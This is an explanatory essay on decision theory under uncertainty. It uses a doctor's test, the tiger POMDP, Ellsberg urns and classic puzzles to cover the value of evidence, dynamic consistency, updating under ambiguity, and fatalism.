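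When several people act for a common goal, their joint policy may not be the best one even if every entry is best given the others. Suppose two doctors who cannot communicate each give a patient one dose of a drug. Two doses of drug X help him, two doses of drug Y cure him, and a mixture does nothing. If both plan to give X, neither can help him more by switching alone, although he would do better if both gave Y. Wentworth's argument therefore gives a condition that the best joint policy must meet, but some worse policies meet it too.

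Dividing by the row's probability also requires that probability to be above zero. Suppose the doctor was certain that the test would show A or B, but the strip turns green. Her prior gives every treatment in the "green" row a score of zero, so it does not favour any of them. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) develops a theory for agents who have well-defined beliefs even after such unexpected events. The theory departs from expected utility only as far as needed to identify those beliefs from the agent's choices.

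So far we have taken the doctor's prior as given. Wentworth instead starts with an agent whose choices are Pareto-optimal across states, meaning that no alternative would do better in one state without doing worse in another. He relies on a standard result that such an agent acts as if she were maximizing a weighted sum of her utilities in the different states. If the weights add up to 1, they behave like probabilities. The result holds in general only if the agent can randomize between her options, for example by tossing a coin. For example, suppose a weak drug is worth 40 whichever illness the patient has. Neither treatment A nor treatment B beats it for both illnesses, yet no prior makes it the best choice, because under any prior at least one of the two treatments has an expected value of 50 or more. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 50 in expectation for either illness, so the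 weak drug is no longer Pareto-optimal if the doctor can do that.

The weights need not be accurate or unique. If a doctor gives the mild drug without testing, her choice is consistent with any prior probability of illness A between 0.3 and 0.7, however common the illness really is. The argument shows that an efficient agent acts as if she had conditioned some prior on her evidence, but not which prior she should have.

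One reader asked Wentworth why his argument involved several decisions when the mathematics works for one. He replied that with one decision, we could leave out the hidden state and describe the agent as valuing certain acts after certain observations. For example, a doctor who always does the opposite of what her only test indicates might just want to give the wrong drug. Suppose instead that she has two equally accurate tests for the same illnesses, and she follows the first but does the opposite of what the second indicates. Result A on either test leaves her with the same posterior, yet she gives different treatments. Unless she is indifferent between the treatments, no prior or utilities for treating each illness can explain that.

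### Free evidence never lowers expected utility

The scores for the separate rows also show the test's value. The scores after result B are the same as those after result A, but with the two treatments swapped.

| | Result A | Result B | Total if given after both results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Treatment B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Mild drug | 35 | 35 | **70** |
| Best entry in the column | 40 | 40 | **80** |

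Without the test, the doctor has to choose one treatment and take its total, so the best she can get is 70. With the test, she can choose the best entry in each column, and these add up to 80.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the second figure can never be lower than the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let $f(a,o)$ be the score of act $a$ in the column for result $o$, which is $\sum_s P(s)P(o \mid s)u(a,s)$. Then

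$$\sum_o \max_a f(a,o) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_o f(a,o)$$

The right-hand side is the value of acting without the evidence, when the agent must choose one act for all results. On the left-hand side, she can choose a different act for each result. She could still choose the same act every time and match the right-hand side, so being able to vary her act cannot make her worse off.

The two sides are equal when some single act is among the best after every result. If the test were right only 65% of the time, the doctor's probability for either illness would never rise above 0.65, and a treatment becomes better than the mild drug only at 0.7. She would give the mild drug whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. The 80% test is worth 10, so she should not run it if it costs more than 10. A perfect test would be worth 30.

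Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse called Eclipse. On one theory of probability, logic determines the chance that Eclipse wins given that the champion jockey is riding, and also the chance given the jockey and much other information. Ayer asked why, if both figures are correct relative to their evidence, anyone should bet using the second. Good answered that someone who acts on more evidence has a higher expected utility, or at least no lower. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a card drawn from an ordinary pack lies face down, so the chance that it is a court card is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards.

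Good's theorem shows why we should gather new evidence, but Ayer had asked why we should use all the evidence we already have. Good answered that we can treat our existing evidence as a record, and that looking something up in a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore applies as long as looking takes practically no time or money. So the doctor who has already run the test has the same reason to look at the result as she had to run a free test.

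The theorem can fail when its assumptions are false. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts a case from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele in which you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography. You prefer the novel for its suspense, but someone offers you a plot summary before you choose. The summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so you would choose the biography instead. You can reasonably refuse the summary, although it is free. The proof assumes that learning something leaves the value of each act in each state unchanged, but reading the summary would make choosing the novel less valuable. Other counterexamples involve predictors.

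The agent must also be sure that she will use the evidence well. A doctor who knew that she would do the opposite of what the test indicated would expect 20 with the test and 70 without it. But the agent does not need to become certain of what she observes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents who update on uncertain evidence using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A doctor who reads the test strip in poor light and is only 90% confident that it shows A could follow that rule.

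### Updating and keeping to the plan

The lookup table shows that an agent who conditions on her evidence will want to carry out her best policy. The converse also holds. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) gave the first formal proof that, for expected utility maximizers, Bayesian updating (conditioning) is equivalent to dynamic consistency. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) reviews the result and proves a version of it.

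They define dynamic consistency by comparing two plans that differ only in the act chosen after one signal, such as result A. If the agent finds the first plan at least as good before the signal, then after result A she must find its act at least as good as the second plan's. They assume that she maximizes expected utility with the same utilities before and after the signal.

When two plans differ only after result A, her ranking of them before she sees the result depends only on the weights 0.4 and 0.1, or equivalently on the conditional probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Dynamic consistency requires her to keep that ranking once she has seen result A. This applies to every pair of acts, including ones nobody has offered her, and an expected utility maximizer's ranking of all possible acts is compatible with only one set of probabilities. Her probabilities after result A must therefore be 0.8 and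 0.2.

It matters that the condition covers every pair of acts. Suppose the doctor's probability for illness A rises only to 0.75 after result A. She values treatment A at 75 and still gives it, so her choice doesn't reveal the mistake. But suppose a new drug is worth 77 whichever illness the patient has. Before the test, it scores 0.5 × 77 = 38.5 in the row for result A, less than the 40 for treatment A, so her best plan assigns treatment A. After seeing the result, she compares 77 with 75 and gives the new drug, abandoning her plan even though she learned nothing from the test that the plan had not allowed for.

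A larger error would affect her choice among the original three treatments. If her probability rose only to 0.65 after a result that matched the illness, she would give the mild drug after either result. Under her prior, that plan has an expected value of 70, while her best plan has an expected value of 80.

A posterior of 0.65 can be correct if the doctor doubts the test. Noor and Yang mainly study agents who doubt the source of their information. Suppose the laboratory claims that its test is right 80% of the time, but the doctor thinks there is an even chance that its results are no better than a coin toss. She then believes the test is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time, so she should move to exactly 0.65. If she made her plans with the same doubts, she is dynamically consistent. The equivalence relates her posterior to her own prior view of the test, whether or not the laboratory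 deserves more trust.

Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, call dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating. Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later choices to agree with her earlier plans, and economists rely on it whenever they treat a series of choices as a single choice of plan at the start. It justifies Bayesian updating only to someone who accepts that requirement, and the later choices of an agent without a single prior may not agree with her earlier plans.

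### Different pasts with the same possible futures

One might object that an action should not depend on the past if the same futures are possible either way. After either result A or result B, the patient may have either illness, and any treatment for one of them may succeed or fail. The doctor would then seem to have no reason to act differently after A than after B.

Results A and B give the possible futures different probabilities. Treatment A has a 0.8 probability of success after result A and 0.2 after result B. The doctor needs these probabilities to choose a treatment, but a list of what is still possible omits them. The result can be relevant without causing anything in the patient's future, because it is evidence about his illness, which will affect his response to the treatment.

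Some differences between pasts really are irrelevant. Suppose the doctor runs the test twice and the errors in the two runs are independent.

| Results, in order | Probability | Posterior for illness A | Best treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 0.34 | 0.94 | Treatment A |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.50 | Mild drug |
| B, A | 0.16 | 0.50 | Mild drug |
| B, B | 0.34 | 0.06 | Treatment B |

The best policy has an expected value of 86.4. If the results disagree, the doctor can forget which came first and still achieve this value, because both orders leave her with the same posterior and the same treatments to choose from. But if she remembers only the latest result, she cannot tell "A, A" from "B, A". Her probability for illness A after a latest result of A is then 0.8, and the most she can expect is 80, which is 6.4 less than under the best policy.

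### Listening for a tiger

These points matter more when an agent has to act many times and each action can affect what happens next. Computer scientists call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has sets of states, actions and observations. In each state, every action has an expected reward and a probability of leading to each possible next state. The probability of each observation depends on the action and the state that follows it. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. The agent sees the observations but never the state.

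*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the idea with an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, with equal probability. The agent receives 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

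If the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left is $b$, opening the right-hand door is worth $10b - 100(1-b)$.

| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One on the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two on the left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| One on each side | 0.50 | −45 |

After one growl, the agent should listen again rather than open a door. It would pick the safe door 85% of the time, but the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for the safe door. Opening a door therefore has an expected loss of 6.5, while listening loses only 1. Two growls on the same side are enough to justify opening the other door. An agent with only one step left should open a door if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and otherwise listen. Two growls on opposite sides cancel out and return the agent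 to its starting belief. It can't recover the 2 it lost by listening, so it should act as it would have at the beginning.

Listening gives a lower reward than opening the safe door, wherever the tiger is, so like the doctor's mild drug, it is not the best action in either state. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) uses the tiger problem to criticize planning methods that are built on solutions for a known state. An agent that knows the state has no reason to listen, and these methods give no reason to listen even when the state is hidden. An agent using them would miss information that would let it make a better choice later.

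How long the agent should listen depends on how long the game lasts. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with exactly two steps left should listen first, however sure it is. If it opened a door immediately, the tiger would move and the agent would know nothing about its new position, so its best last step would be to listen, which loses 1 point. If it listens first and then opens a door, it loses the same point but may choose a better door. In a game that continues indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the general policy for a single round or an endless game as listening until the belief passes a threshold.

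Waiting for a lead of two growls is a compromise between accuracy and speed. With this rule, the agent averages a reward of about 4.0 per door, after subtracting the penalties for listening. Waiting for a lead of three would raise this to about 5.2, because the agent would choose the tiger's door less often. But it would also open doors less often, so its average reward per step would fall from about 1.08 to 0.98. If listening were right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent would need a lead of five.

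### What the agent has to remember

A long game produces an enormous number of histories. After 20 rounds of listening there are more than a million possible sequences of growls, and a policy must assign an action to each. The agent can avoid storing them all by keeping a belief state, its posterior over the hidden state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it replaces its old belief $b$ with

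$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum gives the probability of each new state before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the doctor's calculation, extended to allow for the state changing between observations.

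The belief state is a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has it, more details about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore have the same best continuation, provided the state includes everything relevant to future rewards. If a patient can safely take only one dose of treatment A, the state must include the number of doses he has had. Otherwise, the belief state could omit a fact the doctor needs.

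The agent needs to keep track of how sure it is, so a summary that records only the most likely state is not enough. The tiger is probably on the left after one growl from the left, and also after two, but the agent should listen again after one growl and open a door after two.

Sometimes the agent can remember even less than its exact belief. In the endless tiger game, it only needs to count how many more growls it has heard on one side than on the other, restarting the count whenever it opens a door. Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy in this form a plan graph. The agent tracks its position in the graph and updates it after each observation, without calculating any probabilities. If its hearing is less reliable, the agent needs a larger graph because it has to count further before it acts. There is no general limit on how large the best graph can be relative to the problem.

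An agent that remembers only the latest growl it heard can never be more than 85% sure where the tiger is. Opening a door at 85% confidence loses 6.5 on average, so the best it can do is listen forever, losing 1 at every step.

Remembering can matter even when every observation is the same. In another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a row of four cells, and its goal is the third from the left. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. Each attempt to move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends it the opposite way. If the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the rightmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability rises to 0.74. By then the robot has probably been pushing against the eastern wall and should turn back, but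 without memory it would have no reason to change direction.

An agent without memory can do better by acting at random. Williams and Singh give an example in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, with two states that look the same and two actions. An agent that always takes the same action eventually loses 1 at every step. If it tosses a coin each time, it averages 0. An agent that could remember its last action and reward would soon learn to alternate and then gain 1 at every step.

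They also tested a larger problem, in which an agent moves around a small grid and senses only the walls immediately to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. The best fixed rule for acting on the latest observation earned an average reward of 0.024 per step. A randomized rule that their algorithm learned earned 0.047. An earlier method that used memory earned 0.12, five times as much as the fixed rule.

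## Do plans and later choices still agree without a single probability distribution?

The doctor's later choice matches her plan because she starts with one prior and conditions it on the test result. Many agents have no such prior. Someone may know how common a disease is in a city but have no idea how common it is in each district. Economists call this ambiguity and often represent it with a set of priors, which contains every probability distribution the agent takes seriously. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a cautious rule for choosing with such a set. The agent works out each option's expected utility under every prior and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Statisticians usually count losses rather than gains, so they call this a minimax rule. An agent who follows it can make a plan, learn something the plan allowed for, and then no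 longer want to do what she planned.

### A bet that looks different after the draw

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the bettor wins a prize. If it is not, she learns only that it is not yellow and then bets on red or black for the same prize. This is a dynamic version of a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

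A plan to bet on black wins if the ball drawn is black or yellow. There are 60 such balls however many of them are yellow, so the plan wins with probability 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. If there are no yellow balls, only the 30 red ones win, so the probability could be as low as 1/3. Before the draw, a cautious bettor therefore plans to bet on black.

Now suppose she hears "not yellow". If the urn has $b$ black balls, red wins with probability $30/(30+b)$ and black with probability $b/(30+b)$. Red does worst when all 60 unknown balls are black, and black does worst when none are.

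| | Lowest chance of winning before the draw | Lowest chance after "not yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on black | **2/3** | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | **1/3** |

So she switches to red, and she could have predicted that she would. No single prior produces this switch. A bettor who expects more than 30 black balls prefers black both before and after the announcement, and one who expects fewer prefers red both times. The cautious bettor switches because a different mix of balls becomes the worst case. Before the draw, a shortage of black balls cannot hurt her plan, because every missing black ball is replaced by a yellow one, which also wins. Once yellow is ruled out, having fewer black balls lowers her chance of winning a bet on black.

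The conflict does not depend on worst-case reasoning. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare this game to one in which yellow loses. When yellow loses, people typically prefer red because they know there are 30 red balls. When yellow wins, they typically prefer black because they know there are 60 black and yellow balls together. After "not yellow", the two games offer the same bets on the same urn. A bettor who considers only what she can still win must choose the same colour in both, so she will break her plan in one.

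### When an agent would rather not know

If the prize is $90, a bet on black placed before the draw has an expected value of $60. If the bettor has to wait for the announcement, she will bet on red, and the highest expected value she can be sure of is $30. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $30 to bet early. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility does not apply to her, because it assumes a single prior.

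*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. She knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but not which ones or by how much. Suppose two thirds of her patients have flu. Before she hears the address, she should treat for flu, which will be wrong a third of the time. After she hears it, whatever it is, the share of flu cases in that district could be anything from none to all, as far as she knows. Either treatment could be wrong for every patient there, so the cautious choice is to toss a coin between them, which will be wrong half the time.

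Statisticians call this widening of the range of probabilities dilation. Peter Walley gives an example with a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. After the observer sees the first result, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. That range seems a reasonable description of what she knows, since she has no idea how the tosses are linked, but combining dilation with worst-case choice causes the harm.

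Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the doctor considers every possible relationship between address and disease, she minimises her worst-case expected loss by ignoring the address. If she knows something about the districts, the best rule may be to use the address, ignore it or do neither exactly.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains the conflict between plan and later choice by imagining an agent who plays against a hostile bookie, who picks the true distribution from her set. A bookie who has to fill the urn before the draw can make black a bad bet only by putting in yellow balls, which win the bettor the prize. If he could wait for "not yellow" and then choose the contents, he could leave out the black balls without helping the bettor. Planning to bet on black is therefore right against the first bookie, while switching to red is right against the second. Since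 the urn was filled before the draw, the comparison favours keeping to the plan. But most agents face no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, and a bettor who is merely ignorant can reasonably ask why she should choose as if she faced either.

More accurate evidence can make the problem worse. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the population that matters lies within 1 of the study effect, and the official deciding whether to approve the policy believes that the effect there averages zero overall. Approval is therefore worth 0 under every prior she accepts. She then sees data that indicate the sign of the study effect correctly with probability $p$. Her worst case is a large effect after bad news and a small one after good news. If $p$ is 0.8, her worst-case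 values for approval are −1.8 and 0.6, which average −0.6. With perfectly accurate data they are −3 and 1, which average −1. In general the average is $-(2p-1)$, which falls as the data become more accurate.

The official gets this result by using one prior after bad news and a different one after good news. No single prior in her original set produces both worst cases. Lim argues that agents should use worst-case reasoning after seeing data only if averaging the sets of posteriors gives back the set of priors they started with. This condition would hold if the official dropped her belief about the average and allowed any effect within 1 of the study figure. The worst-case value of approval would then be −1 before the data and −1 on average afterwards, however accurate the data were.

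### Changing the priors, the update or the plan

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) keeps the worst-case rule and conditions every prior on the observation, but restricts which sets of priors an agent may have. It shows that plans and later choices agree if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if taking the probabilities of the observations from one prior in the set, and the conditional probabilities after each observation from any others, always gives a prior in the set.

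The bettor's set fails this test. One of her priors has 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so "not yellow" is certain. Another has no black balls, so red is certain after "not yellow". Combining them gives a prior that makes red certain from the start, as if all 90 balls were red. If she adds this and all the other combinations to her set, a bet on black no longer guarantees her anything, while red still guarantees 1/3. Her plan and her later choice now agree on red, but she has given up a 2/3 chance of winning to guard against an urn that she knows does not exist.

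Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a milder version, where the bettor's probability for the colour corresponding to black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They add that the priors in their model represent the agent's preferences, including her reasoning about later choices, and need not match what she thinks is physically possible. Rectangular sets are more natural when each step brings its own uncertainty. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 1 each day, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in a certain range every day. Any combination of daily chances within that range is then possible. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds a similar condition for another leading theory of choice under ambiguity.

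Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the original set and change how the agent updates it. After "not yellow", she conditions only some of her priors, chosen so that her planned act is still best. In the game where yellow wins, she could keep only the urns with at least 30 black balls. Black then wins with probability at least 1/2, while red's probability could be as low as 1/3, so she bets on black as planned. In the game where yellow loses, she planned to bet on red, so she keeps only the urns with at most 30 black balls.

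So she draws different conclusions about the same urn from the same announcement, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid. She could avoid this here by keeping only the urn with exactly 30 black balls in both games, which makes her indifferent between red and black. But suppose she can also choose a safe option that pays 55% of the prize whether the ball is red or black. Adding this option doesn't change her best plan in either game. To carry out both plans, she now has to believe that black has at least a 55% chance in one game and that red has at least a 55% chance in the other. No single urn satisfies both conditions. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other theories of ambiguity and to minimax regret.

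An agent can also keep her plan without discarding any priors, by remembering what the excluded outcomes were worth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an update of this kind, from a theory called infra-Bayesianism. For each prior, the agent adds the value that the excluded outcomes would have contributed, as a fixed amount, to the value of what remains. In the urn with $b$ black balls, yellow contributes $(60-b)/90$. Betting on black adds $b/90$, for a total of 2/3 whatever $b$ is. Betting on red adds 30/90, for a total that can be as low as 1/3. These totals are the same as before the draw, so she still bets on black.

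The simplest way to restore agreement is to adopt a single prior, but a bad prior can lead to high regret. Aryal and colleagues tested software agents on two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a chance of losing the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, agents that began with a 1% probability of risk and always chose the machine with the higher expected value had a median regret of about 610, compared with about 10 for the worst-case agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had a median regret of about 40, compared with 0.4 for an agent with the correct prior.

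Finally, the bettor can accept that she will switch and plan around it. Economists call such an agent sophisticated, following Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. She knows she will bet on red if she waits, so she doesn't count "bet on black after the announcement" among the policies she can carry out. She will pay to bet early if she can, and otherwise expects to bet on red.

### Choosing a treatment without a prior

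Some statisticians use worst-case rules because they do not want to commit to a prior or even a limited set of priors. A popular choice is the minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest regret across states. It is not obvious what an agent who uses this rule should believe after seeing the data. She could start with all possible priors and condition each one, but if the data are possible in every state, she ends up with all possible distributions again, so she has learned nothing.

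Lim and Park fill this gap by treating the problem as a game in which Nature chooses a prior to maximise the agent's expected regret. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is called a least favourable prior. The minimax rule also maximises expected utility under that prior, so the act it assigns to the data is optimal under the corresponding posterior. An agent who follows the rule acts as if she believed that posterior, and she can ask whether it is believable.

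They apply this test to an example from the economist Jörg Stoye. In a trial, a coin toss assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment. By a fluke, 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 100 get the new one. The old treatment works for 550 of the 1,000, and the new one works for 99 of the 100. The minimax regret rule adds the new treatment's successes to the old one's failures, and selects the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Here the total is 99 + 450 = 549, which is less than 550, so the rule selects the old treatment.

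The new treatment's estimated success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points. Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior puts all its probability on the two rates differing by about 2.3 points, in one direction or the other. No data can change that, so to defend the rule's recommendation, a doctor would have to dismiss almost all of the observed difference as chance, which hardly anyone would do.

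When the two groups are the same size, the rule picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial. It goes wrong in Stoye's example because the groups are so unequal, and coin tosses would almost never produce such a split. But milder cases occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told some men how many others supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who were told signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who were not. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a conventional one-sided test, but the minimax regret rule would withhold the information, because the 7 told men who signed up and the 15 untold men who did not add up to 22, less than half of the 46 men. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups where the rule withheld the information although a test at the 10% level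 or stricter supported giving it. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so the 18 cases are better evidence that the rule can conflict with ordinary judgment than that the information worked in those subgroups.

Their alternative is to build the later choice into the plan. The agent needs a probability $\mu(z)$ for each possible set of data $z$, and a set $Q_z$ of the beliefs she would consider after seeing it. She then chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

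$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\min_{q \in Q_z} \sum_s q(s)\,u(\pi(z),s)$$

She finds the worst case separately for each $z$ and averages the results, so she can fill in her policy one row at a time, as the doctor did, and will still agree with each entry when she reaches it. A second version uses regret instead of utility. Under that version, if $Q_z$ covers the states within a confidence interval around the estimated difference, she picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, which is the new treatment in Stoye's example.

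The sets $Q_z$ need not come from conditioning any prior. Lim and Park think this suits researchers who know what results to expect from a study but could not state a prior over everything that might explain them. But the agent needs definite probabilities for the data, and the bettor has none for "not yellow". If she settled on a probability of 2/3 for it, betting on black would score 1/3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3 and betting on red would score 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so she would plan to bet on red.

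She would reach the same verdict with any other probability above zero. Under one of Lim and Park's axioms, how an agent ranks two acts after seeing some data can't depend on what she would have done or received after seeing other data. That rules out preferring black only because yellow also wins. Epstein and Schneider impose a similar condition, while Hanany and Klibanoff drop it.

### The mother who tosses a coin

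The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that what might have happened can matter to a later choice. In his example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin objects that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and that she can still do either, so she should toss again. She answers that he has had his chance, and gives the treat to Abigail.

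Most people would side with the mother. If she considered only her remaining options, she would have the same reason to toss again after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. The earlier toss matters to her even though, unlike the doctor's test result, it is not evidence about anything.

Benjamin relies on a principle that Peter Hammond defended in the 1980s and called consequentialism, which is distinct from the moral theory of the same name. It holds that a choice at any point should depend only on the consequences still available, and not on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Hammond showed that this principle, together with some further conditions, leads to expected utility theory. Machina replied that it begs the question against people whose preferences do depend on those parts of the tree. In his view, a risk that someone has borne can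 still affect what she wants after it has passed, just as a good she has consumed can.

A defender of Hammond's principle can say that Benjamin has described the outcomes in too little detail. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". After the toss, giving Abigail the treat produces the better outcome, and another toss would add nothing. On this description, the mother can maximise expected utility and consider only her remaining options. But an agent could excuse any inconsistency by writing her history into the outcomes, and the principle would then forbid nothing. It seems fair to include history only where it makes a difference that the agent cares about for its own sake.

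Fairness passes that test, since Benjamin did have an equal chance. The bettor has a weaker case, because she gets the same $90 whether she wins on red or on black, and she has no reason to care, for its own sake, that a yellow ball would also have paid her. If she keeps to black, she does so because it was part of the better plan, and philosophers call this resolute choice.

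## What is there to decide if the outcome is already settled?

The doctor could not change her patient's illness and the bettor could not change the colour of the ball, but what each of them chose still made a difference to the result. An ancient puzzle, the idle argument, threatens even that. It addresses a sick man who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. Either you are going to recover or you are not.
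2. If you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are not going to recover, you will fail to recover whether or not you call one.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The mistake is in steps 2 and 3. Suppose the man will recover because he will call a doctor who gives him the right drug. Then it is true that he will recover, and perhaps it always was, but it doesn't follow that he would recover without the call. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate settles everything, gave this answer in the third century BC. According to Cicero, Chrysippus used the example of the wrestler Milo. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, the man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

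Suppose 90% of people with this illness recover if they call a doctor and 30% recover if they don't. The man then has a strong reason to call, even if he is certain that only one future lies ahead of him. The idle argument would work only if the two percentages were equal.

Sometimes the options are equally good. Kment describes two buttons, one on your desk and one on Mary's. Pressing either will improve the world tomorrow, and the first press disconnects both buttons. You are certain that Mary will press hers shortly after your chance has passed. If you press yours, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press it. An agent's reason to act comes from the outcome depending on what she does, and an outcome can depend on that even when it is already settled.

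Modern fatalists try to do without step 2. In *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, Berkovski considers Jones, who eats cake at 6:01 p.m. At 5 p.m. it was already true that he would. Jones has no choice at 6 p.m. about what was true an hour earlier, and that truth guarantees that he eats, so apparently he has no choice about eating. Berkovski objects that the cake in front of Jones cannot affect what was true an hour earlier either, so by the same reasoning it could not be a cause of his eating. A fatalist who accepts the argument about choices must therefore deny that ordinary events have ordinary causes, which is much harder to believe than that Jones chose to eat.

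### Dancing for a hunt that is over

Many people who reject the idle argument about the future accept the same reasoning about the past. In "Bringing About the Past" (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett asked why. He imagined a tribe whose young men prove their courage by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, and observers then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth.

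A critic could use the idle argument against the chief, saying that the men have already been brave or cowardly, so his dancing is now either unnecessary or useless. The chief can answer as Chrysippus did, by saying that the men may have been brave because he was going to dance.

Dummett proposed a better challenge, in which the chief waits until the observers have reported that the men were cowards and then tries to dance. If he often succeeds and the reports are accurate, dancing will stop being a sign of earlier bravery. If he always finds that he can't dance, dancing is not fully in his power. If he discovers each time he dances that the observers were mistaken, he can't find out about the hunt without first considering whether he will dance. Dummett concluded that the chief must give up one of three beliefs: that dancing makes earlier bravery more likely, that he can dance whenever he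 tries, or that he can know what happened independently of what he intends to do. Acting for the sake of a past event is not contradictory in itself, but it makes little sense for someone who could find out about the event first.

Much of the confusion in these cases comes from the word "change". If changing a fact means making something that was going to happen not happen, nobody can change the future any more than the past. The sick man who calls a doctor and recovers has helped to determine the future, since his recovery depended on the call. He has not replaced a future in which he died, because that was never his future. Learning a fact, as the doctor did from her test, differs from both changing and determining it. People rarely need to separate learning from determining, because most acts that determine something also teach the agent about it. The chief's dancing, if it was a reliable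 sign of bravery, could have taught him something about the hunt without determining anything.

### Is deciding a way of finding out?

One response is to treat every decision as a discovery. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 post on the web forum LessWrong, compares an agent to a passenger in a car who watches the landscape go by and thinks she is driving. On this view, the laws of physics leave the agent no freedom to change what happens, and what she experiences as choosing is learning which possible world she lives in. The post's method for decision problems is to list the possible worlds with their probabilities and see which kinds of agent do well in them.

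One reader objected that real cars have real steering wheels. Drivers, cats and some machines all steer towards goals, the reader argued, and an observer can test whether a system does this, so agency is not an illusion produced by ignorance. Another asked how an agent is supposed to list the worlds. If two agents use the method against each other, each has to predict the other's choice, which depends on her own, so the calculation may never end. The author replied that listing the worlds doesn't require simulating anyone, though assigning probabilities to them requires learning more about the players, and denied that the post was proposing a decision theory. The author thereby concedes a good deal, because a sick man who asks whether to call a doctor wants more than an assurance that he will find out.

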